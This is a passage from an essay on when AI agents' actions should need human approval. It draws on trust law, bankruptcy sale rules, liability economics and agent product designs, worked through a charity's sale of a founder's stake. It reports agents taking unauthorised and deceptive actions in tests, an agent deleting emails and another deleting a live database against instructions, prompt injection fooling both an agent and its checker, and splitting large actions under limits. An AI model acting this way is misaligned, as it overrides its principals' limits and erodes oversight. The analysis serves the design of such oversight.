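The principal is the obvious approver because nobody else knows its wishes as well. The charity's board knows how badly it needs the dividends and how much weight it gives the founder's letter. A judge would have to learn all this from witness statements, while the board could discuss it at its next meeting at almost no expense.

But principals often know little about the subject, and they may see only what the agent shows them, which may leave out the options it rejected. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief about AI agents' conflicts of interest, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and who have an alternative if they dislike the terms.

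Several principals may also want different things. Collas Crill's *In the representation of Summit Services* concerns four Jersey trusts for a family with several generations and branches. The family could not agree even on affairs outside the trusts, some of which went back 20 years or more, according to the Royal Court of Jersey. After long consultations, the trustee proposed dividing the trusts into separate funds for the branches, and the court sided with the trustee. An AI agent that works for a divided group needs a rule about whose approval counts, written before any dispute, so that it can't just ask whoever is most likely to agree.

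### When the principal does not answer

California allows trustees to treat silence as consent. Under sections 16500 to 16504 of its Probate Code, a trustee may send the beneficiaries a notice of proposed action instead of asking a court for approval. The notice goes to everyone who receives or is entitled to income from the trust, and to everyone who would receive capital if the trust ended that day. The trustee must describe the action, explain the reasons and allow at least 45 days for objections. If nobody entitled to notice objects in writing, the trustee is not liable to any current or future beneficiary for that action. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1700* (2016) makes clear that the procedure is optional, so it is a form of protective approval.

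One objection removes the automatic protection. Either side may then take the proposal to court, where beneficiaries who did not object earlier may still oppose it. The objector has to prove that the trustee should not go ahead. In England the burden is on the trustees, as Law Journals notes in discussing *Cotton v Earl of Cardigan*.

The case for treating silence as approval is mostly practical. In *Notice of Proposed Action by Trustee*, a proposal from the trusts section of California's State Bar, Ascher (2015) noted that some trusts have many beneficiaries, and that a person with a tiny share may never reply to anything. Objecting is easy, since a beneficiary can tick a box and return the form without giving a reason. Ascher wanted to let trustees use the procedure for distributions to beneficiaries and to cut the notice period from 45 days to 30, the same as for a court petition, partly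 because 45 days is too slow for selling property.

Lawmakers accepted the change on distributions, but Public.Law's *Probate Code section 16502* still gives beneficiaries 45 days. The difference makes sense because a judge looks at a trustee's court petition even if no beneficiary does, whereas a trustee's notice might get no review at all.

The procedure has limits that would make sense for AI agents too. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 16501* lists the matters for which a trustee may not use it, including the trustee's own pay and accounts, sales of trust property to the trustee and settlements of claims against the trustee. The Senate committee explained that most of these exclusions prevent a self-dealing trustee from gaining immunity because a beneficiary failed to object. Under Public.Law's *Probate Code section 16503*, silence also does not bind a child or an incompetent adult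 unless the trustee serves the notice on a guardian or conservator. A beneficiary whom the trustee can't find after a reasonable search has less protection. The trustee need not send her a copy, and she apparently loses her claim along with the other beneficiaries.

In California, a beneficiary's silence has less effect when a trustee decants a trust, which means moving its property into a new trust with different terms. The trustee must give notice of decanting too, but after the notice period ends, a beneficiary can still argue that the trustee abused its discretion or breached its fiduciary duty (FindLaw, *California Code, Probate Code*).

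An AI agent's principal is likely to miss more notices than a beneficiary does, because software can send hundreds of them in the time a trustee takes to draft one. Suppose an agent sends the charity's treasurer 1,000 notices, 20 of them for bad actions, and he never opens a random 200. If silence counts as approval, about 4 bad actions go ahead unread. If it counts as refusal, about 196 good actions stall. Treating silence as refusal is worthwhile if

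$$4H > 196D, \quad \text{that is, if } H > 49D,$$

where $H$ is again the average harm from a bad action and $D$ the average cost of holding up a good one. For a cheap subscription that the charity can cancel, $H$ is probably not that large. For the founder's stake, a bad sale might lose £2 million, while a delay may cost no more than a second email to the treasurer.

The example understates the risk of treating silence as approval because it assumes that notices go unread at random. An agent, or somebody steering it, could send the worst proposals while the treasurer is on holiday.

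An AI agent could reasonably treat silence as permission for an action that is easy to undo, if the principal has agreed to this in advance for that type of action and the company behind the agent gains nothing from it. Even then, the decanting rule is the better model, so silence would allow the agent to act but the principal could still complain afterwards that the action was wrong. Nobody should infer approval of a £12 million sale from an unanswered message.

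### Protectors and trust directors

Some trusts have their own independent overseer, called a protector. Many trust deeds require the protector's consent without saying how the protector should decide whether to give it. In March 2026 the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, addressed this in *A v C*.

4 Stone Buildings' *Privy Council judgment on the role of a protector in offshore trusts* (2026) describes a narrow role, in which the protector only reviews whether the trustee's proposal is lawful, and a wider role, in which the protector decides whether it is a good idea. According to Mondaq's *Protector powers re-examined*, one branch of the family argued for the narrow role and another for the wider one, and a protector in the narrow role would have to consent to any lawful proposal.

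Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or governor* reports that the first judge to hear the case in Bermuda chose the narrow role, partly because he feared that a protector with opinions of his own could deadlock the trust. The Privy Council disagreed. If the deed does not say how the protector should exercise a power of consent, the protector will ordinarily have a wide, independent discretion. Carey Olsen's *A v C* notes that the judges also recognised a "middle road" that avoids needlessly repeating the trustee's work. Walkers' *Consent as control* (2026) advises that anyone who wants the protector to be only a watchdog must now say so clearly in the deed. Appleby's *Privy Council decision in X Trusts* warns trustees not to expect consent just because their proposal is rational.

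A protector in the wider role is therefore harder to satisfy than a judge in a blessing case. Suppose the charity's trust deed required an investment expert's consent to the sale. In the narrow role, she would have to accept £12 million, since it falls within the valuers' range. In the wider role, she could hold out for £13 million, which might get the charity a better price or lose it the buyer.

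Whoever appoints an overseer for an AI agent should say which role they mean and who decides if the overseer and the board cannot agree. A court could decide. Protectors can also go to court for their own protection. Mourant's *Protector's decision to onshore trusts to pay more taxes* describes a protector with fiduciary powers who asked Guernsey's Royal Court to bless a decision that would mean paying more tax in the UK, and the court did.

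American directed trusts give an outsider more control than a veto would. A trust director makes certain decisions, such as which investments to hold, and the trustee carries them out. Erskine (2026) says in *The Fiduciary Vacuum* that 47 states allow this. He complains that in many of them the director need not be a fiduciary, while the trustee is excused for following the director's instructions.

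Erskine, a lawyer who advises business families, imagines a director who lets an AI platform move a trust's assets around without anyone reviewing each change. The platform harms the beneficiaries. The director owes them no fiduciary duty, the trustee was following instructions, and the software is not a legal person. The beneficiaries do not know that the trust exists, because its terms forbid telling them.

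He says that several American jurisdictions already permit all of this, but his example also requires a trust deed that waives nearly every protection, and most people would not knowingly sign one. The gap he describes could still arise by accident when a company adds an overseer to an AI agent, since the board may assume that the overseer is responsible while the overseer considers himself an adviser. A contract can prevent this by giving anyone who can direct the agent a duty of care to the principal and a duty to keep records.

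### The companies behind the agent, and outside checks on them

The developer of an AI agent and the company that operates it know the most about how it works, and they can read its logs and stop it immediately. They are also the potential approvers most likely to profit from approving an action.

Genasci Smith and colleagues illustrate the conflict with Amazon. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. In May 2026 it merged the agent into "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a user's whole shopping history. Amazon has a reason to keep shoppers in its app and to favour its advertising partners, and it does not tell them how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives. This incentive does not prove that Amazon steers users, but they have no way to find out whether it does, which is a good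 reason not to let a company in that position approve purchases on their behalf.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and the companies that deploy agents, starting with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, refrain from steering users against their interests, and use the data they collect only for the user's task unless the user agrees to more. They would also need the user's affirmative consent for certain high-stakes actions, though the proposal does not require a human decision at every step.

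Someone would still need to enforce the duty. A traveller whose agent books an affiliated hotel at a higher price may never notice, and would have little reason to sue over the difference if she did. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want regulators involved, and want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

A company with a conflict of interest can still be a useful check if it has the power to refuse but not to approve. The charity's operator earns a commission when a sale goes through, so its approval is very little evidence that the sale should go ahead. If it stops the sale because something in the logs looks wrong, the board should take the refusal seriously, because the operator is acting against its own interest.

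Regulators have no such commission, but they could not review every sale. They can more easily decide which companies may offer agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have providers register with the FTC and would create a registry of those that meet basic privacy and security standards.

Outside evaluators also examine systems rather than individual transactions. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. That finding is relevant to a charity choosing an agent, but it doesn't help the charity judge whether £12 million is a fair price.

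The other party to a transaction could also check an agent's authority. Agents now typically present their users' credentials, so a bank cannot tell that it is dealing with software or what the user has authorised. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose credentials that show who the user is, who runs the agent and what it may do. A bank could then refuse a £12 million transaction from an agent with a £250,000 limit.

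### Automated approvers

A company can also have software check its agents' work. FedEx has arranged its AI agents in tiers of managers, auditors and workers, and Uber uses a supervisor agent to manage more specialised ones. Software can check a proposed action in seconds, at any hour, and cheaply enough to use on every trade, a pace human approvers could not match.

How much safety a second system adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent misjudges a proposal. The probability that a bad judgement gets through is

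$$P(\text{both fail}) = a \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{agent is wrong}).$$

Suppose the agent and the checker are each wrong about 5% of company valuations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of cases, or 1 in 400. If the checker goes wrong exactly where the agent does, both are wrong in 5% of cases, or 1 in 20, and the checker has added nothing. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the figure is

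$$0.0025 + 0.3 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 1.7\%,$$

almost seven times the independent rate. The checker is right 95% of the time in all three cases, so its overall accuracy does not tell the charity how much protection it is getting.

The two systems may share errors because they run on the same model, or because the agent chooses the documents that the checker reads. An outsider may also attack both with a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in a text so that an AI system will follow it. If the buyer of the founder's company hid such an instruction in its accounts, it might mislead the agent and then the checker. Using a model from another developer would reduce some of these risks, but it would not help if both models read only a valuation report that leaves out the £3 million warehouse.

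A simple program that enforces fixed limits cannot be persuaded, because it does not interpret the accounts. For the same reason, it cannot judge whether the founder's stake is worth £12 million. But it can block any sale above £250,000 until it receives a valid approval from the board. It can also make an agent wait when the agent would otherwise forget or ignore its instructions. In February 2026 an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. A program that blocked the agent from deleting emails would have prevented this.

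### Who should approve the sale of the founder's stake?

The charity could ask any of these approvers about the sale. The waits and costs in the table are invented but plausible.

| Approver | What it knows best | Stake in the sale | Wait and cost | Whom its approval binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | The charity's needs and the founder's letter | None in the price, though trustees may fear blame | Two weeks, almost nothing | The charity |
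| An investment expert | What private companies sell for | None, if she charges a flat fee | Two weeks, £15,000 | Nobody, unless the deed or a contract gives her a say |
| A judge | The law and the risk of a lawsuit | None | Four months, £100,000 | People who took part, and perhaps others |
| The operator | The agent's workings and logs | A commission from the buyer | One day, nothing extra | At most, the operator itself |
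| An automated checker | The written investment policy | Depends on who built it | Seconds, pennies | Nobody |

The board should decide whether to give the required approval, because the money belongs to the charity and only the board can weigh the founder's wishes against the students' grants. It should ask whether the sale is the best choice for the charity, not only whether the agent's proposal is reasonable. Otherwise, the agent alone would choose between taking £12 million now and waiting for a better offer.

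The board is weak on valuation, so it should hire the expert itself and have her report to it directly. She should be free to call other possible buyers, so that she might find the second bidder without relying on the agent's file. Before the board or the expert spends time on the sale, the automated checker can confirm that the paperwork is complete and flag any bidder whose messages the agent left unanswered. The operator should disclose its commission and be able to stop the sale, but its approval should not count.

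The only reason to involve a court is that the daughter might sue. If the board thinks she will, it has reason to spend £100,000 on court approval. That is a lot of scholarship money, but a long trial might cost much more. The board could commit the buyer during the wait by signing a contract that takes effect only if the court approves. If the buyer will not wait four months, the board must either sell without the court's protection or lose the sale.

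The agent should not choose among these approvers, because it could pick the most lenient. Jersey's Royal Court raised a similar worry about beneficiaries' requests to see trust documents in *M v W Ltd* (2017). If the court only reviewed a trustee's refusal when the trustee applied, but made its own decision when the beneficiary applied, the result could depend on who applied first. The charity can keep the choice from the agent by naming the approver for each kind of decision in the agent's mandate, before there is a buyer.

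## Which actions are worth holding up for approval?

In a normal year the charity's AI agent might make 500 trades in listed shares and bonds, pay 150 grants and receive one offer for the founder's stake. Approving all 651 actions would be about as much work for the board as running the portfolio itself, but if the board approved none, it could learn of the £12 million sale of the stake only after it had happened. The agent's mandate therefore needs a trigger, meaning a rule that identifies, before anyone knows how the actions will turn out, which ones must wait for approval.

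### What makes a decision momentous

English and offshore courts bless trustees' decisions that are momentous. Anthony Gold, a London law firm, says there is no formal guidance on what counts as momentous, and that it depends largely on the size and nature of the trust and how strongly the beneficiaries are likely to object.

The test in Collas Crill's *A practical guide to trustee blessing applications for 'momentous' decisions* (2026) is whether a decision is momentous in the life of the particular trust. Selling £12 million of shares is momentous for a charity with £40 million but might be routine for a large pension fund.

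Finality can make a fairly small sale momentous. The London property in the *H Trust* case was worth only about £1 million. According to *From Bishops To Blessings*, the Jersey court still had no doubt that selling it was momentous, because the sale would dispose of the trust's only asset, end the trust and pay out the whole fund.

Disputes can also make a decision momentous, but they are the hardest trigger to build into software, because an agent that reads only market data has no way to detect that the founder's daughter is angry. The board could let a few named people, such as the trustees and the daughter, refer any proposal to it by objecting in writing. The list should be short, because otherwise anyone with a grudge could stop the agent from doing anything.

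Trustees can manage with a standard as vague as "momentous" because they choose whether to apply for a court's approval, and a needless application mostly wastes money. *When is a trustee's decision momentous and is momentousness sufficient?* (Alexander and Hooper, 2020) discusses two Jersey cases that raised the question of what a court should do with a routine decision. An AI agent that must get approval needs a more exact rule, because an action misclassified as routine goes ahead without review.

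### Sales outside the ordinary course of business

American bankruptcy law has a more exact rule, and it is binding. A company that files for bankruptcy to reorganise usually keeps trading under the same managers, who take on the powers of a bankruptcy trustee, the person who looks after a bankrupt's property for its creditors. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets them buy and sell in the ordinary course of business without telling anyone, but they may sell property outside the ordinary course only "after notice and a hearing". For example, a bankrupt toy shop can keep selling toys but has to give notice before it sells the shop itself.

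The Code does not define the ordinary course of business. According to *Sale, Use or Lease of Collateral*, courts usually apply two tests. The horizontal test compares the transaction with what other companies in the industry do. The vertical test compares it with what the company's own creditors would have expected.

Both tests would suit an AI agent. The horizontal test would be whether managers of similar charities make such a sale without consulting their boards. For the vertical test, a program could compare each proposal with the agent's own logs and hold back a first payment to a new recipient, or a trade five times larger than any before it. But an agent that made slightly larger trades each month would make large trades look ordinary. The program should therefore compare new trades with what the board originally agreed to, not with what the agent has done since.

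Section 363 is also stricter about some kinds of property. Managers may not spend cash in which a lender has an interest, even on routine bills, unless everyone with an interest consents or the court authorises it. If the company promised its customers not to sell their personal data, a sale that breaks the promise needs a privacy ombudsman and the court's approval. A rule based on size alone would let small transactions of both kinds through without approval, even though spent cash and disclosed data are hard to get back in any amount.

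The word "hearing" is misleading, though, because section 102 of the Code, quoted in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 102 Rules of Construction* (2023), allows an act without one if the managers gave proper notice and nobody with an interest asked for a hearing in time. The drafters' statement, reprinted by Justia, confirms this. When a bankruptcy trustee in Ohio asked for an order approving a sale of land, the judge told him that such an order was "neither appropriate nor necessary" (Krasniewski (1981), in *In Re Hanline*).

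*Sale, Use or Lease of Collateral* nevertheless states flatly that such sales need court approval, and sellers have a good reason to get it, because buyers like the protection it gives them. If a higher court later reverses the authorisation, a buyer who acted in good faith keeps the property, unless a court had put the sale on hold during the appeal. Strictly speaking, the managers must always give notice, and they need a judge's decision when somebody objects. The procedure resembles California's notice of proposed action, except that the creditors who receive the notice often have lawyers and a lot of money at stake, so their silence is a better sign that they accept the sale.

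If a creditor does object, the judge has to decide how much to defer to the managers. Bloomberg Law's *So You Want to Sell (or Buy) A Company Under Section 363?* quotes a federal appeals court in *In re Lionel Corp.* (1983) as saying that section 363 "appears to permit disposition of any property of the estate". Lionel wanted to sell its most valuable asset, an 82% stake in a healthy electronics company. The court stopped the sale because the only reason for it was that the creditors wanted cash. It required a good business reason and gave particular weight to whether the asset was losing value. The American Bankruptcy Institute's digest *§ 363* shows a Texas court still applying a "sound business judgment" standard in November 2024.

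Courts disagree more about who must meet the standard than about the standard itself. *Keeping the Ship Afloat* puts the burden of persuasion on the objector. The *Lionel* court instead expected the company to show that the sale would help it reorganise, and the objector to respond with some evidence.

Required approval can also come too late. In November 2021 a New Jersey bankruptcy court approved a sale of dental implants although the company had never asked permission and had already used the money. According to ABI, the court approved the sale because there was no other logical buyer. The decision was probably sensible for the creditors, but it shows managers that they can sometimes sell without permission and get approval afterward. The charity can avoid this problem with its agent because the bank can refuse to release a transfer that the board hasn't approved.

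### Control before or after the harm

Lawsuits after harm occurs are the main alternative to any of these triggers. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared them with control beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The paper is about safety rules for things like factories, but its reasoning also applies to single actions.

Two of them usually favour liability. The person taking the risk tends to know more about it than an official does, so it is better to let her choose the precautions and make her pay for any harm. Liability is also cheap to administer, because most actions harm no one.

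The other two favour control beforehand. People have too little reason to avoid causing harm if they could not pay for all of it, or if they expect to escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to them.

Unlike the board, the AI agent has read every message from the buyer, which is a reason to let it decide without approval. But the agent has no money, the small company that operates it may have little, and the students are unlikely to find out about a bad sale. Liability therefore seems least effective when a loss is large, permanent and hard for the victims to detect.

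Later economists mostly argued for using both safety standards and lawsuits. Shavell himself published a model in the same year in which the two together did better than either alone, with the standard set lower than it would be without lawsuits. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argued that people who can't predict how a court will judge their precautions may take too few, and that a minimum standard can correct this. Schmitz (2000) showed that combining the two can be best even if courts and regulators never make mistakes, provided that some people who cause harm are much richer than others. By that argument, the charity could reasonably set a lower approval threshold for an agent run by a two-person start-up than for one run by a large company with good insurance.

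### A rule for the charity

The board can turn these considerations into a sum. Requiring approval for an action is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot d \cdot (1-r) \cdot L > (1-p) \cdot f \cdot G + c,$$

where

- $p$ is the chance that the action is bad;
- $d$ is the chance that the approver stops it if it is bad;
- $r$ is the share of the loss that the charity could recover later;
- $L$ is the loss from a bad action;
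- $f$ is the chance that the approver wrongly stops a good action;
- $G$ is the gain from a good action; and
- $c$ is the cost of the review and the delay.

The left side is the loss we expect approval to prevent, and the right side is the loss it causes, including good actions that never happen.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that selling the founder's stake is a mistake, which would cost the charity £2 million and could never be put right. The board would catch half of such mistakes. It would also turn down 5% of good sales, each worth £100,000 to the charity, and the review would cost £5,000. Approval would then prevent an expected loss of

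$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £20{,}000$$

at an expected cost of

$$0.98 \times 0.05 \times £100{,}000 + £5{,}000 = £9{,}900.$$

The board should insist on approving the sale unless it could recover more than about half of the loss afterwards. If it could recover 60%, for example, approval would prevent only £8,000 of loss and would not be worthwhile.

Whether approval is worthwhile also depends heavily on the approver. A board that caught fewer than about one bad sale in four would cost more than it saved, even if none of the loss from a bad sale could be recovered. Under the same rule, few charities could justify going to court just to catch mistakes, because the £100,000 in costs is five times the loss that approval would prevent.

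Suppose a bad choice on an ordinary trade would cost £2,000 before somebody noticed and reversed it, a good one would earn £200, and the treasurer's time would cost £25. With the other numbers unchanged, requiring approval would prevent £20 of expected loss per trade and cost £34.80. Over 500 trades a year, the charity would be £7,400 worse off.

The recoverable share, $r$, is easy to overestimate. If the charity has a 50% chance of discovering a bad sale, a 60% chance of winning the lawsuit and a defendant who can pay 80% of the damages, $r$ is only $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, before legal fees.

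The rule also assumes that approval leaves later claims intact, and approval often doesn't. Without approval, the expected loss is $p(1-r)L$. If approval bars every later claim, the charity bears the whole loss from each bad action the approver misses, which is $p(1-d)L$. The benefit is the difference between the two:

$$p(1-r)L - p(1-d)L = p(d-r)L.$$

An approval that ends all claims is worth considering only if the approver catches a larger share of the losses ($d$) than a lawsuit would recover ($r$). With $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.3$, approval would prevent £14,000 of expected loss if claims survived, but only £8,000 if they did not. Approval costs £9,900 in this example, so it is worthwhile only if claims survive. A company whose terms treat every click as a full release can therefore make its approval prompts not worth their cost.

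The sum leaves out some things. A charity that would have to close after one terrible loss should give that loss more weight than its size multiplied by its probability. Review may also change the number of bad proposals. An operator that expects questions may build a more careful agent, or it may leave the checking to the board.

### Why not let the agent decide everything?

A very good agent would have a small $p$ for every action, so the board might hope to do without triggers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out what a principal would have to believe about an agent for doing so to be rational. It considers how closely the agent's values match the principal's, how accurate the agent's beliefs are, and the agent's "reach", meaning the options available to it.

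Take first an agent that shares the principal's values exactly. Herrmann and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Dorst and others, which says that handing over every possible decision is rational only if the principal totally trusts the agent's expectations. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \geq t] \geq t.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the agent's expectation and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the principal's. If the board learned only that the agent expected the founder's stake to be worth at least £14 million, the board would have to expect at least £14 million too. The board would have to defer in the same way on the company's dividends, the daughter's lawsuit and everything else.

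Their own theorem covers agents whose values may differ. Write $u$ for the principal's utility, $V_\omega$ for the agent's, and $[\omega]$ for learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. Delegating everything is rational only if, for any two acts $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}(u(a) \mid [\omega]) > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}(u(b) \mid [\omega]) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}(V_{\omega}(a)) > \mathbb{E}_{\omega}(V_{\omega}(b)).$$

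The agent must share every clear preference the principal still has once she knows the agent's mind completely. A single disagreement breaks this condition, because the condition covers every decision, including one that depends on that disagreement. The board's agent might estimate the value of shares very accurately and still fail the condition because it gives the founder's letter no weight.

The theorem assumes that both sides maximise expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible acts is rich enough. Real AI systems don't fit these assumptions neatly. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this makes unlimited delegation even harder. That is plausible, but the proof does not cover such systems.

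The condition is much easier to meet when the principal delegates only some decisions. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a bet on it at unknown odds. Her agent says 60% when it is going to rain and 40% when it is not. She knows the agent is too timid, and if she saw its forecast, she would take some bets that it refuses. She should still let it decide whether to bet, because it never does worse than she would on her own.

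Another of the paper's examples narrowly favors Alice keeping the decision instead. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and Alice may open it or leave it. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but he is biased and values each result at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Alice gets 2 on average if she always opens the box, and 1.92 if Bob decides, averaged over the 12 equally likely cases. The paper reports a much wider gap on its own scoring scale, but its total for Bob leaves out two successes that its appendix lists.

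Greater reach can reverse such a result. In a third example, Alice and Bob reason identically, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to five, including the two best. She averages 0.67 and he averages 1.90, so she could pay him a fee of 1 to choose for her and still come out ahead. His greater reach could hurt her if the extra boxes were worse than hers.

This suggests that the charity's board should keep for itself the decisions on which its values and the agent's are most likely to differ, even when they are too small to reach a size threshold. For example, a sale to a company the founder detested might raise more questions about values than a larger purchase of listed bonds.

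Herrmann and colleagues add that a principal can learn when to delegate by trying both options and comparing the results, but that this works less well as the stakes rise. The board can learn this way from the 500 trades it will see this year, but not from the sale of the founder's stake, which can happen only once.

### How agent products sort actions

Developers of AI agents have arrived at similar triggers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common design called an approval gate. The software first blocks any proposed action that its rules forbid, then allows any that appears on a list of low-risk actions. A person decides on the rest. The software checks the prohibitions first so that the list of permitted actions can't override them.

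Huang and Zhou sort actions by how easily someone could undo them and how much damage they would do. For the charity, the result might look like this:

| | Small loss if wrong | Large loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Go ahead: draft a contract | Go ahead within limits, check later: buy £200,000 of a listed bond |
| Hard to undo | Go ahead within a budget: order a valuation | Ask the board: sell the founder's stake |

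A separate rule would forbid the agent to delete its logs or raise its own limits, whatever the amount.

Huang and Zhou describe five levels of permission in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from asking approval for every dangerous action to asking for none. They warn that a crude classification of actions blocks safe ones, while a very fine classification becomes hard to maintain.

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed the safeguards in 21 agent products on sale or in use in April 2026 (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). Sixteen let users limit what the agent could reach, such as particular folders or websites. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, and 14 let users write rules for it. None had software check every action against the user's original request, a method popular with researchers.

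Wang and colleagues take this as large-scale evidence that people are a more reliable check than software. But the count only shows what companies choose to build, and they may also like approval prompts because these are easy to add and leave the user with the blame.

They also describe how permissions widen when a user who tires of a prompt clicks a button that always allows the action. None of the 21 products has a principled way to narrow the permission again. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during a development task. Permissions that expire would help. For example, the charity's £250,000 authority could lapse every six months unless the board renewed it.

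### Spending mandates

Payment companies need triggers that a shop or a bank can check for itself. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised.

If the user is present, she sees the exact items and price and signs a cart mandate, which is prior approval of that specific purchase. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, which gives the agent standing authority by describing what it may buy, and can include a price limit and an expiry date.

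The signature makes the limit much harder to ignore than an instruction in the agent's prompt. A shop can refuse an order that exceeds the limit, and in a dispute everyone can see what the user signed. But the agent can still make a bad deal within the signed limit. For example, a mandate to sell private shares for "at least £12 million" would let it accept £12 million while a second bidder was offering £13 million.

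### European and Singaporean rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against trusting them too readily, override their results and stop them.

The article does not generally require anyone to approve each action. Its one strict approval rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police and border work where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

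The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The charity's agent would probably not count as high-risk, since the Act's list of financial uses covers credit scoring and certain insurance decisions about individuals, but not investment.

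Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026 that is closer to an approval trigger than the European law is. It recommends that organisations restrict what an agent can reach and choose checkpoints at which a person must approve, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This focus on what the agent is about to do is more useful for deciding when to stop it than the European law's focus on what a system is used for, because the same agent can pay a £200 invoice and sell a company.

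A wider group has since endorsed similar ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report lists ten principles for managing agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, being able to interrupt it, and human oversight. The contributors acknowledge that some of these practices are much better established than others, and that practices for groups of agents working together are still being researched.

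### Large decisions made of small steps

A limit on each action does little if the agent can divide a large action into small ones. The charity's agent can trade up to £250,000 of listed shares at a time without approval, so it could sell a £12 million holding in 48 trades. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, since brokers routinely split large orders to get a better price.

The board could add up related actions and require approval once sales of the same holding, or payments to the same person and anyone connected with them, exceed £250,000 in any 12 months. It should also cap total losses, because 2,000 unrelated trades that each lose £300 would cost £600,000. Huang and Zhou recommend overall budgets and limits on how often an agent may act, because actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together.

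Preparatory steps are harder to add up because they have no price. In the Guernsey "rolling decision" case, the trustees put the family property on the market before they had decided to sell it, and left no minute of when or why. The endowment's agent could do much the same within its mandate by ordering a valuation, choosing one buyer, sending him the accounts and negotiating for two months. By the time the board saw the contract, the other bidders might have gone elsewhere, and the endowment would lose far more by refusing than it would have at the start.

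American bankruptcy judges watch for something similar. Braniff, an airline that went bankrupt in 1982, wanted to transfer planes, cash and landing slots to another airline, partly in exchange for travel vouchers. The vouchers could be used only in a future reorganisation of Braniff, and mostly by its former employees and shareholders. A federal appeals court blocked the deal in 1983 because it would have fixed the terms of the reorganisation before creditors could vote on them.

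The agent should therefore ask before the first step that narrows the board's choices. In the endowment example, that is probably a promise to one buyer not to talk to others. The board could then approve a whole plan, such as approaching at least five buyers and accepting no less than £12 million by the end of March. The agent could carry it out without asking about each step, but would have to come back to the board if something important changed, such as the valuers finding the £3 million warehouse.

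### Limits, delays and audits

Some actions need more control than the agent's own judgement but aren't worth holding up for approval. A limit is usually the easiest control to apply. It reduces $L$, the largest loss a single mistake can cause, and it works even when nobody is watching. But it restricts good and bad purchases of the same size equally.

A delay gives people a chance to object without requiring anyone to agree. When a bankruptcy sale is large enough that the American competition authorities must be notified, section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code makes the parties wait 15 days unless someone extends the period. Bankruptcy court rules also suspend most sale orders for 14 days so that an opponent can ask a higher court to stop the sale.

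A delay can be worthwhile when approval is not. Go back to the founder's stake with 60% of the loss recoverable, where approval would prevent £8,000 of expected loss and cost £9,900. Suppose the agent instead announced the sale to the trustees and the daughter a week before signing. The week costs £1,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody spots a bad sale in time. Leaving aside mistaken objections, the delay would prevent

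$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 \times £2{,}000{,}000 = £1{,}600,$$

which is more than it costs. If nobody reads the announcement, of course, the charity has only paid £1,000 to wait.

Audits come too late to stop an action, so they suit small actions that can be undone or whose losses are affordable. They also show the board how often the agent gets things wrong, a rate it would otherwise have to guess when applying the cost rule. If 10 of the year's 500 trades are bad, checking 25 at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and checking 100 has about a 90% chance. The board would need several years of the smaller audit to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. The difference matters because at 4%, requiring approval for each ordinary trade would cost £34.60 per trade and prevent £40 of expected loss, which would just about justify the treasurer's time.

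## Does approval of AI agents' actions work in practice?

The charity's approval rule protects the founder's stake only if the AI agent stops before signing the contract and a board member then examines the sale. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly with programmers, whose agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Agents do stop and ask, but the published figures don't show how often they fail to stop. People approve a large share of the requests they should refuse, and tiredness is only part of the reason.

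### Do agents stop and ask?

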